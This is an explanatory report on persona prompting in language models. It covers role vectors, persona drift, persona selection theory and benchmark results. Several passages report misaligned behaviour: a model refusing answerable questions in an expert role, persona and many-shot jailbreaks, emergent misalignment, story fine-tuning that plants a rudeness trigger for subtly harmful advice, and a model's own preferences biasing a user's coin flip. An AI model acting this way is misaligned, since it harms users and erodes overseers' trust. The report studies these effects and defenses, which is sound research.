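# Persona prompting: what happens to an AI assistant's decisions when it plays a historical or fictional character

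## What a persona prompt is and what it could change

A persona prompt tells a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer as a particular person, character or role. It usually comes at the start of a conversation. Examples are "You are a nurse with twenty years on the wards" and "Answer as Socrates". People use personas to get a livelier tutor or game character, to imitate opinion survey respondents, or to hear what a dead philosopher might say about a present-day problem. Researchers use them in experiments because they can keep the model and the question fixed and change only the persona.

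A persona prompt could change only the wording of a model's advice, or it could also change what the model recommends. Suppose an inspector finds a crack in a road tunnel that ambulances use, and a city official asks a model whether to close the tunnel tonight. With no persona, the model recommends closing it. If told to answer as a starship captain from a television show, the model might make the same recommendation in clipped naval language, or it might recommend keeping one lane open under watch.

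A related question is whether personas could do the work of an institution. Suppose a hospital fills the five seats of an ethics committee with one model under five personas, including Socrates, a Kantian philosopher and a ward nurse, and all five approve a drug trial. The hospital would want to know whether it has five judgements or one judgement repeated five times, and who is accountable for the vote if the trial goes wrong.

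### How a model comes to have a default character

Given a text, a language model computes how likely each token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary is to come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce a whole answer.

The model acquires its ability to play characters in pre-training, when it learns to predict a very large body of text. That text includes novels, sermons, court transcripts and forum arguments, so predicting it well means predicting what very different people would say next. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) traces role-play to this stage, because a model that can predict what a character might say can play the character by the same means.

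A model that has only been pre-trained is awkward to talk to because it continues text, and may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore put it through post-training. The methods Lu and colleagues list include fine-tuning on selected conversations, where the model learns to imitate good replies; reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a second model learns which replies people prefer and its scores serve as the reward; and training against a written specification of how the assistant should behave. After post-training, the model mostly predicts the words of one character, a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. This default assistant is the character a chat model plays when nobody requests a persona. On this account, a persona prompt gives a new part to a model that already plays one, and habits from the old part may well carry over. A "no persona" condition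 in an experiment is therefore not neutral.

Personas often go into the system prompt, the text placed before a conversation that tells the model how to behave throughout it. The company that runs a chat service normally writes this text, and users normally do not see it. A user can also write a persona into an ordinary message. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses the system prompt to make the model "a scholar of moral philosophy" who specialises in one ethical framework, and a separate user prompt to give the dilemma, its context, the values in conflict and the task. For comparison, Lu and colleagues recorded the default assistant by asking their models the same questions under plain system prompts such as "Respond as yourself", and again with no system prompt.

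Chance enters when the program picks a token, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how much. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, give the formula for a model that has to answer with a digit from 0 to 5:

$$P(d) = \frac{e^{s_d/T}}{e^{s_0/T} + e^{s_1/T} + \dots + e^{s_5/T}}$$

Here $s_d$ is the model's raw score for the digit $d$, $T$ is the temperature, and $P(d)$ is the probability that the answer is $d$. For example, if the digit 4 has a score of 2, the digit 3 has a score of 1 and the other digits score too low to matter, the model answers 4 about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 62% at 2, and more than 99.99% at 0.1. The scores are the same in all three cases, so ten identical answers at a low temperature can come from a fairly slight preference.

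Researchers choose the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are, to suit their purpose. Costa and colleagues chose 0.1 to keep the randomness consistent across models. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated social world in which models play characters with private goals, used 1 for the characters, to get varied replies, and 0 for the model that graded them. Comparing a single answer from a persona with one from the default assistant therefore proves little, because the two may differ by chance.

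### A persona prompt taken apart

In *Character is Destiny*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a test from decisions that characters face in novels. Their template begins "Please play the role of <Character A> based on the <Profile>", followed by slots for each case's material. One worked example is Jean Valjean, the former convict in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*.

| Part of the prompt | What fills it for Valjean |
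|---|---|
| Name or role | Jean Valjean |
| Traits | A "description": an overall account of his personality and experiences, at most 5,000 tokens long |
| Backstory | A "memory": specific events, as passages from the novel before the decision |
| Scene | A courtroom, where an innocent man faces death because he looks like Valjean, who is now a respected mayor with an adopted daughter |
| Task | A question about what he will do, four options, and an instruction to return one letter |

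The options are to keep silent, persuade the man to run away, confess in court, or look for a legal loophole. Confessing in court is marked as the correct answer.

A persona prompt presents its writer's version of the character. The scene above differs slightly from Hugo's novel, where the accused man faces the galleys for life and Valjean has not yet fetched Cosette, the girl he later brings up. Both changes make the stakes of the choice higher than in the novel. A model that follows the prompt closely is therefore following the writer's summary, which may not match Hugo's Valjean.

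Many persona prompts leave parts out. One example collected in *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), a review of 63 persona studies, is "Speak like Muhammad Ali". It gives only a name and a task, and leaves the rest to what the model learned in pre-training. The character profiles in *SOTOPIA* are fuller, with fields for age, occupation, personality traits, moral values and decision-making style, and a secret that the character wants to keep. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) adds the dialogue so far and a format for the reply, with inner thoughts in square brackets, gestures and actions in round brackets, and speech unmarked. Prompts also differ in framing. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the model as an expert actor about to portray someone.

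### Kinds of persona

"Persona" can also mean a description of the user, but this report covers only personas that the model itself takes on. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, from personalization, where it belongs to the user and the model adapts its help to fit. Another prompt in the collection of Batzner and colleagues, "I am a woman. I have 2 kids", simulates a user persona.

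An occupational persona gives the model a job, such as nurse, judge or mathematician, while a demographic persona gives it traits such as age, gender or nationality. The prompt in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) specifies six demographic traits and tells the model to answer from the perspective of a person who has them. The profiles in *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) combine age, gender, country, social class and political ideology with the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The survey *From Persona to Personalization* (2024) counts occupations as demographic personas, along with hobbies and personality types. For questions about ethics, it seems better to treat occupations separately, because a job implies duties and expertise, whereas an age or nationality mainly prompts a guess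 about the person's opinions.

Fictional characters and historical figures are both named characters with a record against which someone can check a portrayal, but the records differ. Hermione Granger's decisions are in the Harry Potter books, and historians can't discover anything more about her. Socrates was a real person who left no writings, so a Socrates persona is mostly based on Plato's portrayal, and scholars disagree about how closely that matches the real Socrates. Historical figures' actions also don't always match what they wrote.

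Speaking as a moral teacher is different from following one. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) contains a prompt for "an AI assistant that acts according to the ethical teachings of Jesus Christ". The assistant still speaks as an assistant and doesn't claim to be Jesus. Its answers should be judged by whether they fit his teachings, and they don't need to sound like the Gospels.

A theory persona represents an ethical theory or a stakeholder's viewpoint rather than a particular individual. Examples are the Kantian, utilitarian, virtue-ethical, care-ethical and social-contract scholars in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. Such personas are convenient because they have no biography to get wrong. However, the user prompt in that study requires the model to resolve the dilemma "strictly through the framework" assigned to it, so a Kantian argument is no evidence that the model would reason in a Kantian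 way without that instruction.

### Wording, opinion, choice and action

A persona could change four things, and studies of persona prompts do not all look at the same one.

The most visible thing a persona prompt could change is the model's wording. In a scene on the Hogwarts Astronomy Tower in *Character-LLM* (2023), the model has to use "the tone, manner and vocabulary Hermione Granger would use" and know what she knows.

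A model's stated opinion is the view it reports when asked. Costa and colleagues ask each persona to rate, from 0 to 5, how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong, or how much the persona agrees with a moral statement.

When a model chooses among options, as in the Valjean question, it has to take one course and give up the others. A choice is not always easy to tell from an opinion. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, the model judges somebody else's dilemma as an impartial observer. It answers on a five-point scale from strong support for one action to strong support for the other, and it can decline to decide by picking the midpoint.

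A model with tools can affect things outside the conversation. It writes a request in a fixed format, and a program around it carries the request out, for example by sending a message, running code or moving money. Much of what role-play studies call action has no such effect. A character in *SOTOPIA* can "call 911", but the call is only a line of text in a simulated episode.

Evidence about one of these does not settle the next. A persona can easily change a model's style without changing the content of its answers. For example, a model playing a pirate can explain compound interest in pirate slang and arrive at the same sum as the default assistant, so a convincing voice is almost no evidence of the persona's views.

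A questionnaire usually covers one value at a time, so a persona can rate both honesty and loyalty 5 without choosing between them. Valjean must choose between confessing to save an innocent stranger and staying free for the child and town that depend on him, and high ratings for both values don't predict his choice. A model may also choose the confession simply because the plot was in its pre-training data. Xu and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out very popular books and replacing names with placeholders. Where these steps fail, a correct choice measures memory of the book and is little evidence of what the persona would do in a new situation, such as a tunnel with a crack in it.

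The largest gap is probably between choosing an answer and taking an action. A multiple-choice question presents a decision and lists the options. A model using tools has to identify the decision itself, come up with options, and stick with one over many steps, while the persona instruction gets further back in the text. Post-training may also have more influence when the model is asked to delete a file than when it is asked to pick the letter B. Personas may still matter when a model acts, but that has to be tested directly.

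The changes also don't have to happen in order. The prompt in *Emergent Alignment* forbids any explicit mention of Jesus, the Bible or Christianity, but calls for mercy and care for the vulnerable. If such a prompt works as intended, it changes the substance of the advice while the vocabulary gives no sign of a persona, so a reader who looked only for the character's voice would miss the change.

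*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) addresses the gap between what a model reports about itself and what it does by measuring both in the same models under the same personas. The models answered standard personality questionnaires and completed tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over when some carry rewards and others penalties. Another tests whether the model abandons its answer to a moral dilemma once a user disagrees. The cards exist only as text, so the experiments test what a model chooses but not how it uses tools.

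## How a model represents a character: theory and measurements inside the model

Questionnaires and card games show what a model answers under a persona, but not what the persona changes inside the model. Some researchers have therefore recorded the numbers a model computes while it plays a character. Most of these researchers start from a theory about what playing a character involves.

### Simulators, role play and persona selection

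*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, proposes a general account of language models based on the idea that predicting a text means predicting its speakers. It compares the model to a machine that runs simulations and treats the speakers as things inside the simulation, so a speaker can be honest or cruel without the machine being either.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chat model to an improvising actor. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a model need not choose one. It gives answers that fit the earlier ones, so if the user regenerates the last answer, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, a model playing a starship captain need not have a fixed opinion for the captain about tunnels before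 someone asks.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply this line of thought to chat assistants, and they claim no originality for it. They published the piece on a research blog of Anthropic, the company behind Claude. In their account, pre-training teaches a model a whole range of possible characters, and post-training supplies evidence about which of them the assistant is. One can write this as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

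$$P(c \mid x, y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'} P(y \mid x, c')\,P(c')}$$

Here $c$ is a hypothesis about the assistant's character, $x$ is a training prompt and $y$ is the reply that training rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant starts out 99% likely to be a helpful programmer and 1% likely to be a malicious one. A malicious programmer plants a security flaw half the time, and a helpful one leaves such a flaw 1% of the time. After a single training example with a flaw in it, the probability that the assistant is malicious rises from 1% to about 34%. Training doesn't carry out this calculation. Marks and colleagues claim that the results look roughly as if it did, but they think that strictly equating training with this kind of updating goes somewhat too far.

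This would explain emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code also start to express a wish to harm people. Somebody who plants flaws in code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared models before and after such training and found "misaligned persona" features in their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. One of these, a "toxic persona" feature, controlled the effect most strongly. According to Marks and colleagues, this feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, so the bad behaviour seems to draw on characters the model had already learned.

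### What the theories predict about a persona prompt

A persona prompt doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). According to the simulator account, the prompt works like the opening of a document, which the model continues with whatever the speaker would plausibly say, including the speaker's decisions and mistakes as well as their vocabulary. According to the role-play account, repeated answers may also come from slightly different versions of the character, all of which fit the prompt.

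On the persona selection account, the prompt is further evidence about who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* uses this idea to explain a well-known attack in which a user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant agreeing to harmful requests. The examples become overwhelming evidence that this assistant agrees to everything. A line asking the model to play a starship captain is much weaker evidence, and it competes with all the evidence from post-training.

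The theory does not settle whether the captain replaces the assistant or is a part the assistant plays. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what agent, if any, is behind a character. At one end, the model is a neutral machine that only runs the simulation. At the other, it is an alien agent that wears the character as a mask. Between these, it is like an actor, who may be faithful or unfaithful. An unfaithful actor playing Hamlet might slip in a plea for higher actors' pay. Similarly, an assistant playing a ruthless captain could keep its own caution about tunnels.

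Marks and colleagues also report an experiment in which the assistant's preferences affect what it writes for a user. In the text, a user will flip a coin to choose between a dice problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model has to continue the user's words with the result of the flip. It gave the side that leads to the dice problem a probability of 88% and the other side 1%. Before post-training, the same model usually gave close to even odds across 50 versions of the text. Marks and colleagues don't think this result decides between the views they discuss. Still, if the assistant's preferences can affect a user's lines, they may also affect the lines of a character it is prompted to play.

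A persona prompt can change what a model does as well as how it sounds. Lu and colleagues gave three models 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona likely to comply with it, such as an extremist who promotes violence. The models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, against 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the question without the persona. The rival reading is that a persona prompt changes only surface text, so that the captain and the default assistant would close the tunnel equally often. In its strict form this reading is wrong, because the personas changed whether the models complied. However, attackers choose such personas because they work, so the rival reading could still be right about milder ones.

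### How researchers compute a vector for a character

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. One can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the difference between two points as a direction. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu and colleagues used these points and directions to map how characters relate to one another in three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their procedure has five steps.

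1. With the help of a language model, the researchers listed 275 roles, from gamer and lawyer to oracle and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. Each model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which makes 1,200 answers per role. One question asks how the model views people who take credit for others' work.
3. A second language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers kept a role if at least ten answers played it fully or at least ten played it partly, and they treated the two groups separately.
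4. They took the activations in the middle layer of the model and averaged them over all the tokens of the answers they had kept. This average is the role's vector.
5. They did the same for the default assistant, again with 1,200 answers.

The researchers then looked for the directions along which the role vectors differ most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, account for 70% of the differences. The first direction is nearly the same in all three models. Characters such as the bard, the ghost and the trickster are at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants are at the other. The default assistant is near the consultants' end, only 3% of the full range of roles from the edge. On the next nine directions it is well inside the range, 27% to 50% from the nearer edge.

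Lu and colleagues computed the Assistant Axis by subtracting the average activations of all the fully played roles from the default assistant's average activations. The axis points from playing somebody else towards being the assistant, and it runs close to the first direction above. Something like it exists before post-training too. When the researchers pushed two purely pre-trained models along the axis, the models more often continued the words "My job is to" with supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose.

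Characters near the assistant's end hardly displace it. When prompted to be a researcher, a debugger or a lawyer, the models typically took on the job but still called themselves language models. Qwen, playing a debugger, was asked its name and gave its own name and its developer's. It became "Alex Carter", a software developer with over ten years' experience, only when the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant. So a prompt to play a lawyer on an ethics committee may well produce the default assistant with a job title, and the surface reading could be nearly right for such personas.

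### Drift, and holding the model in place

A model's position on the axis also moves during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users who talked with each of the three models for up to 15 turns, in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant's end in conversations about coding or writing. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI, although nobody had asked for a persona. The researchers call this persona drift. The content of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next reply's position. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model near the assistant's end, while emotional disclosures and requests for a particular author's voice moved it away.

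A requested persona can fade in the same way. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it complied with several unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen's activations returned to the assistant's normal range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. People ask advisers many practical questions, so a persona adviser's recommendations might change over the course of a conversation.

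To hold a model near the assistant, the researchers set a floor under its position on the axis, a method they call activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the model's position along the axis and $\tau$ is the floor. If the position is 2 and the floor is 5, the bracket gives −3, and the formula moves the activations 3 units towards the assistant. If the position is above 5, nothing changes. The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded, which is about the default assistant's average. They applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the persona attacks fell by nearly 60%, and scores on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence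 did not get worse.

In this one case, the capped Qwen model was still willing to play the broker. But it no longer made the choices that went with the role, and instead steered the user towards legal alternatives or refused.

The users were simulated, and a language model did most of the grading, though its grades matched a human's on 91.6% of 200 answers about harm. None of the three models was a frontier model or used the long reasoning that many current systems produce before answering.

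### Traits in the course of pre-training

If post-training only selects a character, the material for that character should already exist after pre-training. Chen and colleagues (2025) had earlier found directions in a model's activations for single traits, such as evil or sycophancy (agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong), and named them persona vectors. To find one, researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then its opposite, average the activations in each case, and subtract the opposite's average from the trait's. Researchers can then strengthen the trait by adding the vector to the activations while the model writes, a method called steering.

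Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied when such vectors first appear. They used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish saved copies from throughout its pre-training, and tested 17 of these copies for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. For the purely pre-trained copies, they replaced the persona prompt with a description of a malicious person called Alex and had the model continue the text with what Alex would do about a neighbour's lost wallet.

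Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of the model's pre-training. They may exist earlier, but the method only works on a model that can already write coherent sentences. The evil trait reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training.

Early vectors also steered the chat model after all of its post-training, even though the earliest ones had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Results on a second model, Apertus-8B, were mostly similar, except that vectors for evil from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pre-training "sets the persona" and that post-training only adjusts how strongly it shows. That is a broad conclusion to draw from four traits in two small models.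 The steering effect is also modest. In one comparison on a purely pre-trained model, steering raised the average score for evil from about 2 to about 14 out of 100.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) changed the pre-training data by inserting short comments into about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token collection. In each comment, a first-person voice reflects on the text so far in light of a written set of values. Post-training then taught the assistant to speak in that voice, a step they call persona binding. The comments appeared from the start of pre-training for some models and only near its end for others, and all the models had the same post-training.

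The early models followed the written values more closely. In moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, they picked the risky option less often than the late models did. The gap was about 4 percentage points for a model of 1.7 billion parameters and 19 for one of 3 billion, which also had five times as much training text. The late models resisted attacks at least as well. The benefits shrank when post-training used ordinary assistant replies, which don't match the voice. These results are consistent with the claim, which comes up again with the moral questionnaires, that moral susceptibility comes from pre-training and moral robustness from post-training. But the models are very small by current standards, and the dilemmas measure which of two options a model assigns the higher probability, which is not a close measure of what it would do.

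### What stories about people do to the assistant

If the assistant is one character among many, it might pick up traits from the others. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests this by fine-tuning chat models on fiction. The researchers used a language model to write 6,000 short stories, each about a person who asks for advice and a helper who gives it. In some stories, the person asking starts insulting the helper, who stays friendly but begins to give subtly harmful advice. In the rest, nobody is rude and the advice stays good. None of the stories includes an AI. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 to produce these stories when a user asks for one.

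Afterwards, an automated user held ordinary conversations with the model on twelve subjects the stories had not covered, such as a kitchen circuit breaker that keeps tripping. The user became rude in half the conversations.

| Model | Harmful advice, polite user | Harmful advice, rude user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without the stories | 0% | 0.3% |
| After 6,000 harmless stories | 0% | 0.9% |
| After 5,900 harmless stories and 100 with sabotage | 0% | 16% |

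The middle row is the important control because it shows that training on stories does not by itself cause the harm. The assistant gave sound advice to polite users, so it had learned the condition that triggers the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

Preferences carried over too. In a second set of stories, the helper gives good advice about spreadsheets, and only the description of their hands and posture suggests whether they like the work. Kimi-K2.6, another chat model, later had to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories about people who like spreadsheets, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% after stories about people who dislike them. Copying phrases can't explain this, since no character had said they preferred one task to another.

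The assistant picked up more habits and views from characters who resemble it. In one experiment, helpful characters talked about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The assistant picked up the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. In another experiment, advisers linked to universities such as Yale defended one view about our duties to future generations, and advisers linked to less famous universities defended the opposite view. The model gave future-focused answers 54.8% of the time when the advisers linked to the more famous universities put the future first, and 21.1% of the time when they put the present first.

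These effects come from training, so the 16% doesn't estimate how much of Socrates a prompt brings out. Training on stories changes the model's weights, so the effect is present in every later conversation, even when nobody mentions a character, and the assistant still calls itself an AI. A persona prompt names the character openly and leaves the weights unchanged, and its effect ends with the conversation.

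When the researchers gave the trained model a system prompt for a dismissive persona, it switched from the helpful character's animal to the dismissive character's, even though the prompt didn't mention animals. A persona prompt can therefore change more than the model's wording. It can also bring in behaviour that the model has merely associated with similar characters. This is a risk because the person writing the prompt may not know what that behaviour is. For example, a prompt for a stern judge could bring in whatever stern judges do in the training text.

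*Story Imprinting* also complicates the persona selection account. A story about two people gives no direct evidence of what the assistant is like, and a helpful adviser who mentions bees when someone says "don't" is unlikely to be a character the model learned in pre-training. The paper instead proposes that the model carries a pattern over from one situation to another when its internal states in the two are similar enough.

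### Why a direction is not a judgement

None of these measurements shows that a model has reproduced a character's judgement. A role vector is an average over as many as 1,200 answers. Averaging keeps what the answers have in common, such as a manner or an attitude, but loses the steps the character took from a particular case to a decision, which make up most of a judge's reasoning.

The vectors also come entirely from the model's own performances. The second model in step 3 checked whether an answer played the role fully, but it had no record of a real person to compare the answer with. If a model has a shallow idea of a prophet, its prophet vector will capture that shallow idea. The 275 roles are types rather than individuals, so a vector for "philosopher" would not distinguish Socrates from Kant.

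A character's position on the Assistant Axis is a poor measure of its morals. Angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant, yet Qwen answered more harmful questions after a demon prompt than after an angel prompt. Across all the roles, distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52, where 1 is a perfect correlation). When Lu and colleagues looked at ordinary assistant replies, all the differences between characters together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects the replies' topics and sentence structure, and could easily include the substance of a decision.

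Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R²A*, separate two steps that a single vector runs together:

$$\pi(\tau \mid x, p) = \int q(z \mid x, p)\, P(\tau \mid x, z)\, dz$$

The left side is the probability of a complete answer $\tau$, given a task $x$ and a persona prompt $p$. On the right, $q$ is the probability that the model settles on a version $z$ of the persona for this task, and $P$ is the probability that this version leads to the answer. A Socrates persona can therefore fail because the model settles on the wrong Socrates, perhaps one who only asks questions, or because it settles on a good one and then argues badly. The paper proposes this to explain why one fixed prompt for a responsible professional helped on some tasks and hurt on others. But nobody observes $z$ directly, and a bad answer does not show which step went wrong.

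### Objections to "persona" as a concept

Several of these researchers acknowledge that "persona" is loosely defined. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that the literature uses it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character", and their own four personas are traits. Marks and colleagues list "What, precisely, is a persona?" among the open questions. The loose definition makes the evidence look more unified than it is, because the word covers things as different as a direction for rudeness, an average of 1,200 answers given as a ghost, and a habit of mentioning bees.

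The persona selection account is hard to refute. When an assistant behaves like a person, that counts as evidence for the account. When an assistant claims that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to portray a competent assistant but lacks the ability. That may be true, but if failures can be explained this way, proponents of the account need to specify in advance which failures would count against it. Marks and colleagues do call for testable predictions, and they say they don't know how much of an assistant's behaviour the account covers.

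Minder and colleagues define a persona more strictly, as the set of hidden characteristics that stay the same across everything one speaker writes. The speaker may be formal at work and casual with friends, but their values must be consistent, so that persona and situation together predict what the speaker will do. By this standard, a prompt has not produced a persona if the model reasons as a strict Kantian about lying and as an easy-going utilitarian about drug trials, even if it imitates the character's voice well.

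## Tests with scored answers: examination questions and games

A character's position on the Assistant Axis doesn't show whether the character decides well. To measure that, researchers need questions with known answers or choices whose quality they can work out, such as those in school mathematics, science examinations and board games. These tests don't cover ethics, and a persona that finds better chess moves may still give bad advice about a tunnel. But they can test whether a persona changes only the model's wording. If so, the model should get the same questions right and make the same moves with or without the persona.

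### The Star Trek prompt

The starship captain comes from an experiment in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024), in which Battle and Gollapudi tested whether "positive thinking" in the system prompt helps a model with arithmetic. They combined five openings (including "You are an expert mathematician" and no opening at all), three task descriptions and four closing lines, such as "This will be fun!", to make 60 system messages. They tried each one on Mistral-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama2-70B, with up to 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. An answer counted only if the number was exactly right.

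Compliments in the system message had no consistent effect, and they made far less difference than having the model write out its reasoning. When Llama2-70B wrote out its reasoning first, it solved 63% of 100 problems with no system message and between 62% and 70% with a compliment. When it had to give the number straight away, it solved 18% with no system message and did no better with any of the compliments.

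Battle and Gollapudi then used an automatic optimiser to write the prompts. This program has the model propose instructions for itself, tests them on practice questions and keeps the best. It also writes the opening words of the model's answer. For Llama2-70B with 50 practice questions, it produced a request for "Command" to "plot a course through this turbulence and locate the source of the anomaly". The opening it wrote for the answer starts with "Captain's Log, Stardate" and says that the course has been plotted.

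The paper's scores give little support to its remark that an affinity for Star Trek seems to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. The remark is easy to retell as a claim that chatbots do better at maths when they play starship captains.

| Prompt for Llama2-70B | 50 questions used to find the Star Trek prompt | 50 evaluation questions |
|---|---|---|
| Star Trek prompt | 66% | 52% |
| Best of the 60 hand-written messages | 44% | 68% |
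| No system message | not reported | 60% |

The optimised Star Trek prompt solved four fewer problems than no system message on the evaluation questions, which were not used to find it. Even the worst hand-written message got 56% on those questions. The best hand-written message was chosen by its score on the evaluation questions, so each of the two prompts looks better on the questions used to select it. Battle and Gollapudi prefer the Star Trek prompt because its average over both sets is higher, 59% against 56%, but over 100 questions that is a difference of three answers.

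Even if the gain were real, it would be little evidence about a captain's judgement, because the prompt doesn't tell the model to be a captain and grade-school problems don't involve weighing one risk against another. The optimiser ran twelve times, once for each combination of three models and four sizes of practice set, and only one run produced anything like Star Trek. With 100 practice questions, the same model's run produced a message in which the life of a president's adviser depends on the answer. One of the prompts for Llama2-13B contains a worked solution to 2x + 3 = 7 that gives x as 4, when it is 2. The model still solved half the problems in both sets of questions with that prompt, so a prompt can apparently do as well as its rivals even when it contains an error.

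### Expert personas on factual questions

A more common use of personas is to tell the model that it is an expert. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, point out that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all suggest this in their developer guides, with examples such as "You are a world-class Python developer". The reasoning resembles the simulator account. Experts' writing contains more correct answers than other people's, so a model that continues an expert's text should give more correct answers.

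Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 personas on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to natural science. Of the personas, 112 were occupations, and most of the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. The paper's latest version uses newer models with public weights, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

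No persona improved accuracy significantly over asking the question alone. Most made no difference, and some lowered the score. None of the 162 personas affected the accuracy of two Qwen models, one ten times the size of the other, while quite a few lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 70B. Personas whose job matched the subject of the question did slightly better than those with other jobs. Telling the model whom it was talking to ("You are talking to a lawyer") also worked slightly better than telling it that it was a lawyer.

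In the same data, accuracy rises a good deal if one takes the best persona for each question, but this means choosing the persona after seeing the answer. If ten personas guess at random on a question with four options, at least one will be right 94% of the time. Crediting a group of personas with the best answer among them is therefore the same mistake. When Zheng and colleagues trained programs to choose the persona in advance, the programs often did no better than a random choice.

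*Playing Pretend* repeated the test in December 2025 with harder questions and six commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first set of questions was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the field score 65% on it, and skilled outsiders with web access score 34%. The second set was 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The researchers asked every question 25 times under each prompt at a temperature of 1, so a single lucky answer had little effect on the results.

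On GPQA, no expert persona reliably beat the baseline on any model. Matching the expert to the subject, such as using a physics expert for physics questions, didn't help either. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona, and there were nine significant losses.

The two exceptions both involved Gemini models. All five expert personas raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro, and the engineering expert raised it by 8.9 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.8 points on GPQA when it played a young child who "sometimes mixes things up". Basil and colleagues treat both results as quirks of the particular model. That seems right for the child persona, because a confused child would not be expected to know doctoral-level chemistry, and a study with dozens of comparisons will probably produce a few odd results by chance. It is less clearly right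 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, because all five expert personas raised its score, although the gain did not carry over to the next model in the same family.

The baseline may also have left little room for improvement. The test's standard system prompt was "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly", so the model already had a flattering description without the world-class physicist persona.

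Personas with little knowledge had a clearer effect. The researchers tried a layperson, a young child and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA, and the four-year-old also lowered GPT-4o's. Accuracy fell further when the persona was supposed to know less. A persona prompt can therefore keep a model from giving a correct answer it would otherwise give, but it can't add knowledge missing from the model's training.

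A four-year-old can only guess at a doctoral physics question, so a model that played one faithfully would score no better than chance. By that standard, the losses are surprisingly few, since the study reports significant ones on GPQA for only two of the six models. The other four apparently kept using what the default assistant knows while playing the child.

Gemini 2.5 Flash took some of its roles more literally. When the prompt made it an expert in an unrelated field, it refused to answer in about 10.6 of every 25 attempts, usually citing a lack of expertise. A real economist might well do the same with a chemistry question. The persona changed what the model did as well as how it sounded, but it left the user without an answer to a question the model could have attempted.

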